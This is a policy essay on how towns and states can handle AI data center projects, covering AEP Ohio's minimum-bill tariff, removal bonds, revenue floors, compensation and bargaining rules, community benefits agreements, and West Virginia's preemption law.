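The argument for letting investors judge demand depends on investors paying for their own mistakes, but with data centers they often pay only part of the cost. Investors lose what they spent on the building and the chips. A failed project can also leave behind power lines that other customers must pay for, a half-finished site and a shortfall in the local budget.

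These losses can occur without a collapse in AI, because a tenant may move to a site with cheaper power or a lender may pull out during construction. A general fall in demand would be worse because many projects would fail at once and there would be little demand for the spare capacity. The Citizens Research Council calls much of the investment in AI data centers "highly speculative." Officials can ask who would pay if the council is right, whether or not they agree with it.

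Stranded cost is the largest of these risks. If a utility builds capacity for a data center that never fills up, the utility's shareholders may lose nothing, because regulators usually let it collect the cost from its other customers. Unlike Hayek's investor, the utility may not bear its own losses, so its forecasts need outside checking.

Ohio shows how far off those forecasts can be. Data center developers asked the utility AEP Ohio for more than 30,000 MW, while its customers' combined demand has peaked at 8,000 to 10,500 MW in recent years. In 2025 the utility began charging developers for studies and then asked them to sign long contracts.

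| Stage | Data center demand |
|---|---|
| Initial requests | More than 30,000 MW |
| Developers paid for a study | 13,023 MW |
| AEP's forecast for the regional grid, September 2025 | 11,100 MW |
| Developers signed contracts by February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports the figures for paid studies and signed contracts. Demand fell by more than half when developers had to pay for a study, even though a study cost at most $100,000. AEP (2025) then assumed in its forecast that 85% of the remaining demand would appear, but developers signed contracts for about half of the forecast amount.

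Some of the missing demand was probably real, from developers who went to other states or decided to generate their own power because they disliked the new terms. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which opposes those terms, says the 30,000 MW figure was already speculative, so the fall from it may be less impressive than it looks. Either explanation supports asking for money before building. Officials didn't have to decide which data centers were needed, because developers showed this by what they were willing to sign.

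### How AEP Ohio's minimum bill works

AEP Ohio's contracts use a large-load tariff, which sets special terms for very big customers. The state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), approved it in July 2025 to protect other customers from paying for underused lines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had backed a rival plan. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival plan would have shifted more costs onto households.

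The terms, set out in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, cover new data centers of 25 MW or more. A customer agrees to a maximum draw, called its contract capacity, and has up to four years to build up to it. The contract then runs for another eight years. Throughout, the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. For contracts above 75 MW, the formula is:

minimum billed = 57.5 MW + all contracted capacity above 75 MW, but never more than 85% of the contract

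A data center with a 100 MW contract must pay for at least 82.5 MW (57.5 + 25). For a 200 MW contract, the same formula gives 182.5 MW, but the minimum is capped at 85% of the contract, or 170 MW. The cap takes effect at about 117 MW, so every larger data center pays for at least 85% of what it reserved.

Suppose a company signs for 200 MW with the slowest allowed buildup, and the charge for capacity is $10 a month per kilowatt, a round number chosen for this example. Applying the formula to each year's contracted amount gives these minimum payments:

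| Year | Contracted | Minimum billed | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 82.5 MW | $9.9 million |
| 2 | 130 MW | 110.5 MW | $13.3 million |
| 3 | 160 MW | 136 MW | $16.3 million |
| 4 | 180 MW | 153 MW | $18.4 million |
| 5 to 12 | 200 MW | 170 MW | $20.4 million a year |
| Total | | | $221 million |

Suppose the utility builds for 200 MW and needs $24 million a year to cover the cost, but AI demand disappoints and the data center never draws more than 60 MW. If the data center paid only for what it used, it would pay $7.2 million a year, and other customers would have to pay the remaining $16.8 million. With the minimum bill, they would pay $3.6 million. Under AEP's previous minimum, which was 65% according to the law firm Vorys, they would have paid $8.4 million.

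Leaving early doesn't help the company much. It can't end the contract until five years after the buildup period, and it must then pay a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Only three years remain at that point, so the fee equals the minimum charges it would pay by staying to the end.

A company that goes bankrupt can't pay, so weaker customers have to provide collateral worth half of the total minimum payments, or about $110 million in the example. If the company failed after two years, it would still owe about $198 million, and the collateral would leave roughly $87 million of that uncovered, less whatever the utility could earn by serving someone else. If a customer cancels before the data center opens, or delays the project by more than a year, a separate agreement requires the customer to repay all of the utility's construction costs.

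The collateral rule favors big companies. A customer can avoid posting collateral if it has a high credit rating and enough cash, which in the example means more than $1.1 billion. Google can easily meet both requirements, but a new developer with a good site may not. The rule protects ratepayers, but it also makes it somewhat harder to compete with the companies that already dominate the business.

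A minimum bill may not cover the full cost of power lines, which last for decades, if the customer leaves after 12 years. Buckeye Power and AMP, which supply power to small-town and rural utilities, preferred the plan that the regulator adopted, but they argued in their *Joint Post-Hearing Brief* (2025) that neither plan did enough to stop transmission costs from shifting to others. A minimum bill also does not address the higher price that everyone on the PJM grid pays for capacity.

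Manufacturers appealed the tariff to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025, saying that it unfairly singles out heavy users of power, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). They have a point about consistency, since a steel mill that closes early strands the same kind of power line as a data center would. This is a reason to base the terms on a customer's size and risk instead of on what it makes.

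Minimum bills still leave some judgment to officials. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026) reports that AEP Ohio cut some disputed forecasts by as much as 33% in July 2026, after manufacturers challenged them and the regulator's staff agreed that several were much too high. A state commission can check a utility's numbers because it has engineers and access to the contracts. A zoning board can't do this, but it can usually just ask the utility or the commission whether a contract with a minimum bill is in place.

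### Paying to clear an abandoned site

A zoning board has more reason to worry about what happens to the land if a project fails than about market demand. Another company may buy an empty data center, but a half-built one with no power connection may sit unused for years. If the owner is a shell company with no other assets, the town could end up paying to secure or clear the site.

A removal bond deals with this in advance. The developer pays a surety, usually an insurance company, to guarantee the cost of clearing the site. If the owner walks away, the surety pays the local government and then tries to recover the money from the owner. Many places already require something similar for wind and solar farms.

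The bond also returns the forecasting to someone who loses money if the forecast is wrong. If a surety thinks a project is likely to fail, it will charge more or refuse to cover it. If clearing a site would cost $20 million and the surety charges 1% a year, the developer pays $200,000 a year, which is trivial for a hyperscale campus. If the surety instead quoted 10%, the town would learn that it considered the project risky, which no council debate about AI could show.

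Whether the money is enough depends on the details. A job that costs $20 million today would cost about $42 million in 25 years if prices rose by 3% a year, so the town needs to update the amount regularly. The bond should be in place before construction starts, because the developer could abandon the site half-built, and it should stay in force if the owner sells. If no bond or fund backs a promise to restore the land, the town has to rely on the company being able to pay. The Citizens Research Council recommends a guarantee from the parent company if the applicant exists only to own one site.

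### Protecting the local budget

Lost tax revenue is harder to insure against. Van Buren Township, Michigan, expects a Google data center to bring in an average of $9.3 million a year for all local taxing bodies. It expects the yearly amount to vary from $6.3 million to $12.7 million as the taxable value of the equipment rises and falls. This range assumes that the data center operates as planned.

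The Citizens Research Council suggests negotiating a revenue floor, under which the company makes up the difference if its taxes fall below a set amount. With a floor of $9 million, Google would owe another $2.7 million in a year when its taxes came to $6.3 million. Schools could then plan their spending without guessing how many chips the company will buy.

Saline Township got a different protection, a clawback clause in the tax break that its settlement required. The clause lets local governments demand repayment if the project doesn't meet certain conditions. When the township approved the break in July 2026, it also used a valuation of $4.8 billion instead of the $43 billion that Oracle had proposed, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). A clawback can recover only taxes that the township gave up, so it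 can't replace the revenue lost if the chips are never installed.

A board that asks for a bond or a revenue floor doesn't have to judge the demand for AI. A developer that expects its data center to succeed should find these guarantees cheap, since it doesn't expect to pay out on them. If it refuses all of them, the board can turn the project down because residents would bear the loss if it failed, even if every member believes the demand is real.

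## Paying for harm and bargaining over consent

A removal bond protects a town if a data center fails, but a successful one can still harm its neighbors, even if the developer could easily afford to compensate them. The government could charge the developer for the harm, the developer and the neighbors could negotiate a price, or the law could let the developer build as long as it pays compensation. The choice affects who gets the money and who has to estimate the harm.

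Suppose a site is worth $100 million more to a developer than the next-best one, perhaps because power is available sooner. If the data center is built there, the neighbors lose $60 million through noise, spoiled views and lower home values. If the next-best site has no neighbors, choosing the first site produces a net gain of $40 million, but its neighbors are worse off unless someone compensates them.

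### A charge equal to the harm

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing harmful externalities, such as factory smoke. A tax equal to the damage gives the factory owner a reason to count that damage as a cost.

With a charge of $60 million, the developer in the example still builds and keeps $40 million of its gain. If the harm, and therefore the charge, were $140 million, the developer would go elsewhere. Officials have to estimate the harm, but they don't have to forecast demand for AI, because the developer compares the charge with its own expected profit.

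A charge that depends on the harm also changes how the developer builds. Suppose quieter fans and a sound wall cost $15 million and cut the neighbors' loss from $60 million to $25 million. The charge falls by $35 million, so the developer saves $20 million by installing them.

A fee that doesn't depend on the amount of harm gives a developer no reason to reduce it. In St. Louis, Missouri, a developer agreed to pay $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. That fee is the same for loud fans as for quiet ones, so the city also needs its separate rules on sound barriers and generator tests.

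Penalties can also be far too low. According to AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, the fine for violating the data center ordinance in Benton County, Arkansas, is $1,000. If new fans would cost $1 million, a company has little financial reason to install them unless the county can fine it repeatedly. *Local Interventions* recommends permits that officials can revoke.

Pigou's tax goes to the government. The neighbors still lose $60 million unless officials pass the money on to them.

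### Bargaining from a clear right

The economist Ronald Coase questioned this approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that both sides contribute to a harm, because noise would bother nobody if nobody lived nearby. One of his examples was the English case *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879). A confectioner had used noisy machinery for many years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the shared wall and won a court order to stop the noise. Coase observed that the two could have struck a deal whichever way the court ruled. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise.

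If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach whichever outcome has the higher total value. Who holds the right at the start then determines only who pays. Suppose the neighbors in the data center example have a veto. They will accept anything above $60 million, and the developer will pay anything below $100 million. If they settle on $80 million, each side gains $20 million. Now suppose the developer may build freely. The neighbors would pay up to $60 million to stop the project, but the developer wouldn't give it up for less than $100 million. The data center is built either way, but the neighbors are $80 million better off with the veto.

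Coase used the case where bargaining costs nothing to show that the law matters because real bargaining is slow and expensive, and often fails.

### Buying consent or overriding it

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed distinguished rights by how other people can acquire them. Under a property rule, a buyer needs the owner's consent and must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can override the right by paying an amount set by a court or agency. A house has both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but a government that needs the land for a road can take it if it pays the market value.

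A local veto works like a property rule if the community can sell its consent, while compulsory compensation is a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed also described rights that their holders can't sell. Monterey Park's ban comes close to this, since only voters can lift it.

The table applies these rules to the example. All amounts are in millions of dollars, compared with using the next-best site.

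| Rule | Built here? | Developer | Neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free building | Yes | +100 | −60 | +40 |
| Charge paid to the government | Yes | +40 | −60 | +40, including 60 for the government |
| Veto with bargaining, at a price of 80 | Yes | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| Veto without bargaining | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compulsory compensation | Yes | +40 | 0 | +40 |

A veto that nobody can sell is the only rule that forfeits the $40 million gain. Under the other rules, the same data center gets built, but the gain is divided differently.

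The ranking changes if the harm is $140 million, because the data center then does more damage than it is worth.

| Rule | Built here? | Developer | Neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free building, no bargaining | Yes | +100 | −140 | −40 |
| Free building, neighbors pay 120 to stop it | No | +120 | −120 | 0 |
| Charge paid to the government | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, with or without bargaining | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
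| Compulsory compensation | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, a veto works equally well whether or not the community can sell it. If developers can build freely, the neighbors can avoid the loss only by raising at least $100 million to pay the developer not to build. They are unlikely to raise it, since each household would hope that the others pay. Such payments would also encourage developers to propose projects they never meant to build.

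### Harm outside the town

Suppose the harm is still $140 million, but half of it falls on people outside the town, who have no part in the negotiations.

| Rule | Built here? | Developer | Town | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free building | Yes | +100 | −70 | −70 | −40 |
| Town veto with bargaining, at a price of 85 | Yes | +15 | +15 | −70 | −40 |
| Town veto without bargaining | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
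| Compulsory compensation for the town only | Yes | +30 | 0 | −70 | −40 |
| Compulsory compensation for everyone harmed | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer and the town both gain from their bargain, but it is still a bad one because people who had no part in it lose $70 million. A charge would prevent this only if it covered these outsiders' losses too. If the harm were the original $60 million, split the same way, the data center would still be worth building, but outsiders would lose $30 million and receive nothing. Any agreement between one town and one developer has this serious weakness, because effects on power prices and rivers can reach far beyond the town.

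Compulsory compensation for everyone performs best in these examples because the officials in them know how large the harm is. If officials valued a $140 million loss at $70 million, the developer would build, and half the loss would go uncompensated. Estimates of the fall in home prices near large data centers range from about 1.3% to 7.2%. For 1,000 homes worth $400,000 each, the total loss would be between $5.2 million and $28.8 million. A fall in prices also reflects what typical buyers would pay to avoid the noise, but a family that has lived in its house for 30 years might want far more to accept it.

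### Why bargains fail

If every household must agree, a few can block the deal by holding out for more money. Suppose 1,000 households share the $60 million loss equally, so each loses $60,000, and the developer can pay at most $100 million. If 43 households demand $1 million each, the total exceeds that limit even if the rest accept $60,000 each.

A majority vote solves the holdout problem, but it also lets the majority accept a deal that harms mainly a minority. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 households live near the site and would lose $150,000 each, while the other 600 would lose nothing. If the developer offers every household $80,000, the 600 can outvote the 400, who would each end up $70,000 worse off.

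Something like this is happening in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. In June 2026 the developer NorthPoint promised every household $10,000 if officials approve the first of up to 15 data center buildings on a 1,300-acre site, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). About 4,500 households are eligible, for a total of $45 million, and NorthPoint plans another $120 million in local support over 15 years. Ed Parks, who lives in a community beside the site, said the company was trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and those a couple of miles away. A 7.2% loss on a $200,000 home would be $14,400, more than the offer, while a household that can't hear the site would gain the full $10,000. If NorthPoint divided the $45 million among the nearest 500 households, each would get $90,000.

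The township had already rejected the project on zoning grounds, and NorthPoint was challenging that decision in court as of September. Neither side knows for certain who has the right to decide, which makes a fair price harder to find. A developer that expects to win in court has less reason to pay for consent.

Bargains also fail because each side hides what it knows. Suppose a town's loss is $60 million, and it thinks the site is equally likely to be worth an extra $100 million or $70 million to the developer. If it asks for just under $70 million, it gains almost $10 million for certain. If it asks for just under $100 million, it has an even chance of gaining almost $40 million, or almost $20 million on average. The higher demand has the higher average gain, but half the time it drives away a project that could have left both sides better off. Confidentiality agreements make such mistakes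 more likely because a town can't easily find out what similar towns received. In *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, the Federation of American Scientists says that when it began looking, it found only one agreement that was both signed and publicly posted, and that it had to use public records requests to get some of the others.

Residents don't know their own losses in advance, because they can't hear the fans until the data center opens. A payment that depends on later noise measurements or home sales would reduce this problem. For example, the developer could promise to pay the difference if a nearby house sells for less than an independent appraiser estimates it would have been worth without the data center.

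Officials who negotiate for residents may also spend the money on things other than compensating those most affected. In Warrenton, Missouri, the payment schedule includes $45 million for the county sheriff and $30 million for emergency services over 15 years. This may be a good use of public money, but it helps a family beside the generators no more than one across the county. Festus, Missouri, did more for the nearest residents. Its agreement lets the owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet sell through a voluntary buyout program, from the first project permit until three years after the data center gets its occupancy permit.

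Finally, a town has little left to withhold once it has issued permits, so it needs promises it can enforce. In Pima County, Arizona, the agreement for Project Blue gives figures for community contributions but leaves the payments to the developer's sole discretion. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements has binding employment requirements, but its own summaries describe terms in three of them that seem binding. Warrenton's developer owes extra payments if it misses its job targets, El Paso can reduce the developer's tax rebate, and St. Louis has set damages for hiring too few people.

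### Limits on selling permission

American law also limits how much a government can charge for its consent. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that money a government demands in return for a land-use permit must be closely connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. In the example, a town could probably defend demanding the $60 million its residents would lose, but it would have more trouble defending $80 million, which includes a share of the developer's gain. The rule therefore makes a veto work more like compulsory compensation.

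Voluntary contracts give a city more freedom, but Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* warns that the city must still avoid terms that could lead to a claim that it has taken private property. Residents' groups and unions can also negotiate their own contracts with a developer, which WRI's *Powering Progress* calls private agreements. A group that signs one can usually enforce it without the city, but the neighborhood's residents may not have elected that group to speak for them.

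### When an offer of money backfires

Payment can reduce support for a project. The best-known evidence is a survey that the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published as *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). In 1993 they interviewed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. They asked each person whether they would accept the repository, then asked again with compensation from the government. The offers varied from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year.

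Support fell from 50.8% without payment to 24.6% with it, and the size of the payment made no difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that a separate survey of 206 people found a drop from 41.0% to 27.4%. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also raised the offer, up to $8,700, for people who had refused the first one, but only one person changed their answer.

They concluded that money had displaced a sense of civic duty, an effect economists call crowding out. People who would have accepted the repository because the country needed one somewhere stopped seeing that as a duty once they were offered money.

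One weakness of the survey is that respondents would not receive the money or live with the result of their answer. The same people also answered both questions, so some may have treated the second as a test of whether they could be bought. Others may have taken a large payment as a sign that the repository was dangerous, though Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered and rejected that explanation. The actual vote in 1995 differed from the survey. A narrow majority of the canton rejected the repository, but Wolfenschiessen, which would have received compensation, voted for it.

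Other research is mixed. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, reviewed laboratory and field studies and called the evidence for the effect "compelling," although Frey was defending his own theory. In Nevada, Kunreuther and colleagues (1990) found that tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year neither raised nor lowered support for a nuclear waste repository by much. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed rewards for giving blood, which people often do out of duty, and found that almost all the rewards increased donations.

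Crowding out probably matters less for data centers than it did in Switzerland. Money can displace a sense of civic duty only in people who have one, and few people think they owe a private company a site. Large majorities of Americans oppose having a data center nearby. Cash can still offend people, and many Hazle residents called NorthPoint's offer a bribe. A guarantee of home values would be harder to call a bribe, because it pays only people who lose money.

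### Auctions and volunteer hosts

A developer or a state can avoid some of these problems by asking many towns what they would need before anyone chooses a site. Kunreuther and Paul Kleindorfer proposed a sealed-bid auction for unwanted facilities in 1986. In a simple version, each town names the smallest payment it would accept, and the developer chooses the site that leaves it with the most money. Suppose three towns bid on a different project (amounts in millions of dollars):

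| Town | Value of the site to the developer | Payment requested | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Without payments, the developer would choose A, which has the most valuable site and the largest harm, instead of B. The auction can also discourage towns from exaggerating their losses. Suppose the developer must pay B the highest amount B could have asked for and still won. That amount is $35 million, which leaves the developer with the same $35 million it would have made in C. B can't raise its payment by asking for more than its true loss of $20 million, and doing so risks losing a deal that would leave its residents $15 million better off.

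Poorer towns would probably ask for less, because a given sum means more to people with little money. An auction may therefore send data centers to poor places even if the noise would be just as bad there. Town officials would submit the bids, so the auction would not by itself help the households nearest the site or people outside the town. In practice, towns have mostly competed by offering tax breaks to attract data centers, not by asking for payment to accept them.

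Volunteer schemes give communities time and a right to withdraw. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to learn about hosting a repository for nuclear fuel in 2010, and 22 showed interest. In 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to continue. In Sweden, the nuclear industry made an agreement in 2009 with two towns competing to host a repository. About three-quarters of the promised investment would go to the losing town, since the winner would get the jobs. Paying the loser also made it less likely that either town would agree just for the money.

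Other schemes failed to secure a site. Massachusetts passed a law in 1980 that required developers of hazardous waste plants to negotiate compensation with host towns, but none was built. Congress created an office in 1987 to find a volunteer to host nuclear waste, but the office closed in the 1990s without finding one. Wyoming's governor had stopped one interested county from continuing.

The successful schemes took more than a decade, which is far too slow for a company that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in chip rent over a six-month delay. But a state could ask communities to volunteer before any developer applies, and prepare zoning, power and water in those that agree. Developers might then pay extra for a site with willing neighbors, because it would save them time.

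### Three recent agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer commits to payments or certain conduct in return for a community's support. Jordan and Stoll (2025) argue in *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* that towns have more bargaining power than they may realize, because developers are in a hurry. Some towns use that power much better than others. The table compares terms from three agreements, mostly as the Federation of American Scientists describes them.

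| Term | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Frederick County, Maryland | Festus, Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | More than $110 million | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station |
| What the developer gets | Exemption from new data center zoning | Zoning frozen during construction | No tax on equipment for five years, then reduced tax for 20 |
| Noise limit | Background level before construction | 55 decibels at the boundary | 60 decibels at homes' property lines, as city code already required |
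| If the developer breaks a promise | Court orders, or money from a bank guarantee | Damages, after 60 days to fix the problem and nonbinding arbitration | Mediation, then a lawsuit for limited damages |

Lancaster had little bargaining power because its zoning officer advised in February 2025 that the existing code allowed the proposed data centers, so the city couldn't simply refuse them. But it was about to write stricter rules, and in effect it offered an exemption from them in exchange for community benefits. A November 2025 draft of the contract, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), includes this exemption. For one of the two campuses, it applies only if the owners submit plans within two years.

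Lancaster still obtained strict terms. The city's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, a summary for residents, says each campus may use up to 20,000 gallons of water a day, while the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000. The developer gets no tax breaks from the city. Anyone who buys a campus must take on the same obligations.

The draft's enforcement terms are weaker. Only the city and the owners can enforce the contract, so a resident kept awake by the fans has to persuade the city to act. The owners must test the noise when they finish the buildings, but after that the city can request a new test only once every two years, and only after a complaint it considers reasonable. If a test shows a violation that the owners don't fix, the city can ask a court for an order that could shut the data center down. The city might be reluctant to use such a powerful remedy against a large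 local taxpayer.

Under the draft, the owners promise to use only clean electricity, but if they have a ten-year contract for at least 80%, they can settle the shortfall with a single payment of $2.5 million or $5 million, depending on the campus. This works like a liability rule, since the owners can pay a price fixed in advance instead of fully complying. The noise limit works more like a property rule, because they can't exceed it without the city's consent.

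The $20 million is split equally between an economic development fund and a clean energy fund. Two of the six people who decide how to spend the development money represent the data centers' owners. The payments depend on two of the three planned buildings, so the third, which is about as large as the other two together, adds nothing to either fund. A letter of credit (a bank guarantee) secures the money, so the city doesn't have to sue for a missed payment. But under the draft, only $250,000 was due within 30 days. The rest depends on the owners getting final permits, closing construction loans and opening the buildings.

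Frederick County announced its agreement with the developer Catellus on September 1, 2026, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists describes the agreement both as executed and as open for public comment. The developer would fund schools, parks, a fire engine and other projects, and the county could move money between them without asking the developer. The noise limit is 15 decibels below what the industrial zoning allows, which most people would hear as roughly a third as loud. The developer would cut its maximum use of drinking water from 1.5 million to 300,000 gallons a day after paying for a system that supplies treated wastewater for cooling.

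In return, the county would give up some of its power to restrict the project later, because passing rules that did so would automatically break the contract. Residents had wanted to vote on the zoning for the area, but Maryland's supreme court blocked the referendum. The payments may be good value for the county as a whole, but they aren't evidence that the people nearest the site consented. Similarly, WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reports that supervisors in Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, voted 2–0 to approve a data center project with a $14 million agreement despite opposition.

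In Festus, the payments depend on the tax break, so part of what the developer gives the city is money that local governments would otherwise have collected as tax. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the agreement provides $18 million for a community fund over the life of the project and gives the developer an estimated $529 million in tax rebates. The city still expects to keep hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax, and might have received none of it if the developer had gone elsewhere. But residents who hear only about the $18 million would not know that most of the negotiated money goes to the developer.

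Most of these promises are too recent to judge by results. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists didn't know of any data center that had closed, so nobody has tested the terms on clearing an abandoned site. Money from ordinary taxes has a longer record. Jordan and Stoll report that Henrico County, Virginia, put $60 million of data center revenue into an affordable housing fund, which it expects to support 750 homes over five years. The county could do this without a special contract because it hadn't given away the tax revenue.

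### What companies promise every host

Large technology companies now also make general pledges to host communities. In January 2026 Microsoft promised not to ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. In October Amazon announced its Data Center Commitment, promising to use cleaner backup generators and disclose more about energy and water use, according to Levy and Huamani (2026) in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*. Amazon and Google say that they, like Microsoft, have stopped requiring officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Google and Meta officials said they were trying to be more open with communities.

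Giving up tax breaks could be worth far more than a community fund, judging by the figures from Cedar Rapids. More disclosure would help towns negotiate. The pledges are easy to check against what a company does in the next town, so breaking one could damage the company's reputation.

A company can usually change a general pledge without asking the communities that relied on it. Pledges by Amazon or Google also don't bind an independent developer that hasn't yet found a tenant. *It's impossible to build without them* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Sam Burleigh, who helped found a residents' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, calling the commitments "propaganda." A town can find out how serious a company is by asking it to put the pledge into the permit or a signed contract, with a measurable limit, regular reports and a bank guarantee for any money promised.

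## When states and nations override local decisions

A town can win good terms from a developer largely because it can refuse the project. A state can take that power away, or it can stop a data center that the town has already agreed to host.

The argument for letting a state decide is that many of a data center's harms and benefits fall outside the town. The town may therefore refuse a project that would do more good than harm overall, or accept one that would do the opposite. A governor or legislature answers to more of the people affected, and so has some reason to correct both mistakes.

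A state that wants a project built over local objections normally uses preemption, which means passing a law that removes or limits a lower government's power to decide. It may only need to withhold a state permit to stop a project.

### West Virginia's certified data centers

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, applies to "high impact" data centers, which *West Virginia Code §11-6N* defines mainly by size. A facility qualifies if it has at least 90 MW reserved for its servers and their supporting equipment and enters service on or after July 1, 2025. A group of buildings under one owner can qualify together. The definition sets no minimum number of jobs or minimum distance from homes.

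Under the West Virginia Legislature's *§5B-2-21a. Data Centers*, a company notifies the state when it meets the definition or expects to, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 14 days to confirm the certification. The section doesn't require a public hearing or require the Secretary to weigh a project's benefits against its harms. It also exempts whatever the company identifies as confidential business information from the state's freedom of information law.

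*West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* bars counties and cities from applying their rules on zoning, noise, lighting or views to a certified project. They also can't require a building permit, inspect the construction, or pass any new rule that would limit the project "in any way." The owner must still follow the state building code and pay local taxes, fees for services such as fire protection, and utility charges based on the cost of service.

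The law gives other utility customers some protection. If a project gets its power from a microgrid (a local power system that can supply its own users), customers outside the microgrid's district can't be charged for equipment built solely to serve it. But a new pipe or power line that also serves anyone else may fall outside this protection.

The legislature's stated reasons include competition with China and the security risk of having so many data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. It also found that data centers have effects that "transcend local borders," citing environmental concerns, energy use and regional growth. Those are good reasons for a state to take charge of power and water, but poor reasons to cancel local limits on noise and lighting, which mostly affect the neighbors. The statute doesn't replace those limits with state ones, though it lets the Department of Commerce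 write rules.

### Where the property tax goes

HB 2014 also redirects much of the tax revenue that might have made a county want a data center. The bill applies to regular levies, the ordinary property taxes that pay for county government, schools and cities. Once the state certifies a data center, the state divides the regular-levy revenue from any increase in the property's value. The table shows how it would divide $10 million.

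| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State fund for cutting income tax | 50% | $5 million |
| Host county | 30% | $3 million |
| All counties, by population | 10% | $1 million |
| State economic grants | 5% | $500,000 |
| State electric grid fund | 5% | $500,000 |

Excess levies, additional taxes that local voters approve, stay with local governments and schools. Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, therefore overstated the loss when she said that Tucker County would once have received 100% of the revenue and would now get only 30%. It is less clear who receives the levies that repay local bonds. The statute applies their rates only to the property's value before certification, but the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution* shows bond levies going to counties and schools.

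The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities Local Governments and Schools* (2025) works through a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County. The county commission would receive about $4.7 million, compared with $6.2 million under the old rules. If the $4.7 million is 30% of the total tax revenue, the total is about $15.5 million, of which $9.3 million would previously have gone elsewhere, mostly to schools. The center reads the law as returning none of that money to the schools. Their real loss would probably be smaller, because West Virginia reduces a school district's state aid as its own property tax revenue grows.

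HB 2014 does prevent one kind of wasteful bidding between West Virginia counties. Counties often attract companies by accepting a negotiated payment in place of the full property tax, and the law bans such deals for certified data centers.

Even Morganne Tenney, whose job as head of the Putnam County Development Authority is to attract business, objected to the limits on counties and to the tax split, though she thought the state meant to create a new source of income (MetroNews, *Local officials still question property tax split, zoning restrictions on data center*, 2025). In January 2026, *Senate Bill 652* (Garcia, 2026) proposed raising the host county's share to 80%. In late April, the state code still set it at 30%.

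### The Ridgeline project in Tucker County

Tucker County is a rural area of ski slopes, state parks and unusually dark night skies. A company called Fundamental Data wants to build Ridgeline, a data center and power complex, on a former coal-mining site there. It would start with 291 acres and a gas-fired power plant of roughly 785 MW, with diesel as backup fuel, according to NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026). Local news reports say it could eventually cover 10,000 acres.

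HB 2014 prevents local governments from setting lighting limits for certified projects. The Northern Virginia Astronomy Club, which holds an annual event in the region, calculated that the first phase could increase sky glow near Blackwater Falls State Park by 528%, but found only a minimal effect at Spruce Knob, another popular stargazing site. Casey Chapman of Fundamental Data told NPR that the company would use "well-designed" lighting but that safety and security came first. A local government could normally turn such a promise into a rule with a measurable limit.

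Opponents have turned to challenging state permits instead. The Sierra Club and the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy appealed the project's air-quality permit, and a second appeal challenged redactions in the application. The state's Intermediate Court of Appeals dismissed both in August 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *ICA dismisses two Tucker Co. data center environmental cases*). The dismissals were on procedural grounds, and the groups have asked the courts to review their challenges properly (Schulz, 2026, *Community, Conservation Groups Ask Courts To Properly Review Challenges To Data Center*). Also in August, regulators cleared the project in a separate dispute over whether the company controls its site (Patel, 2026, *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia*).

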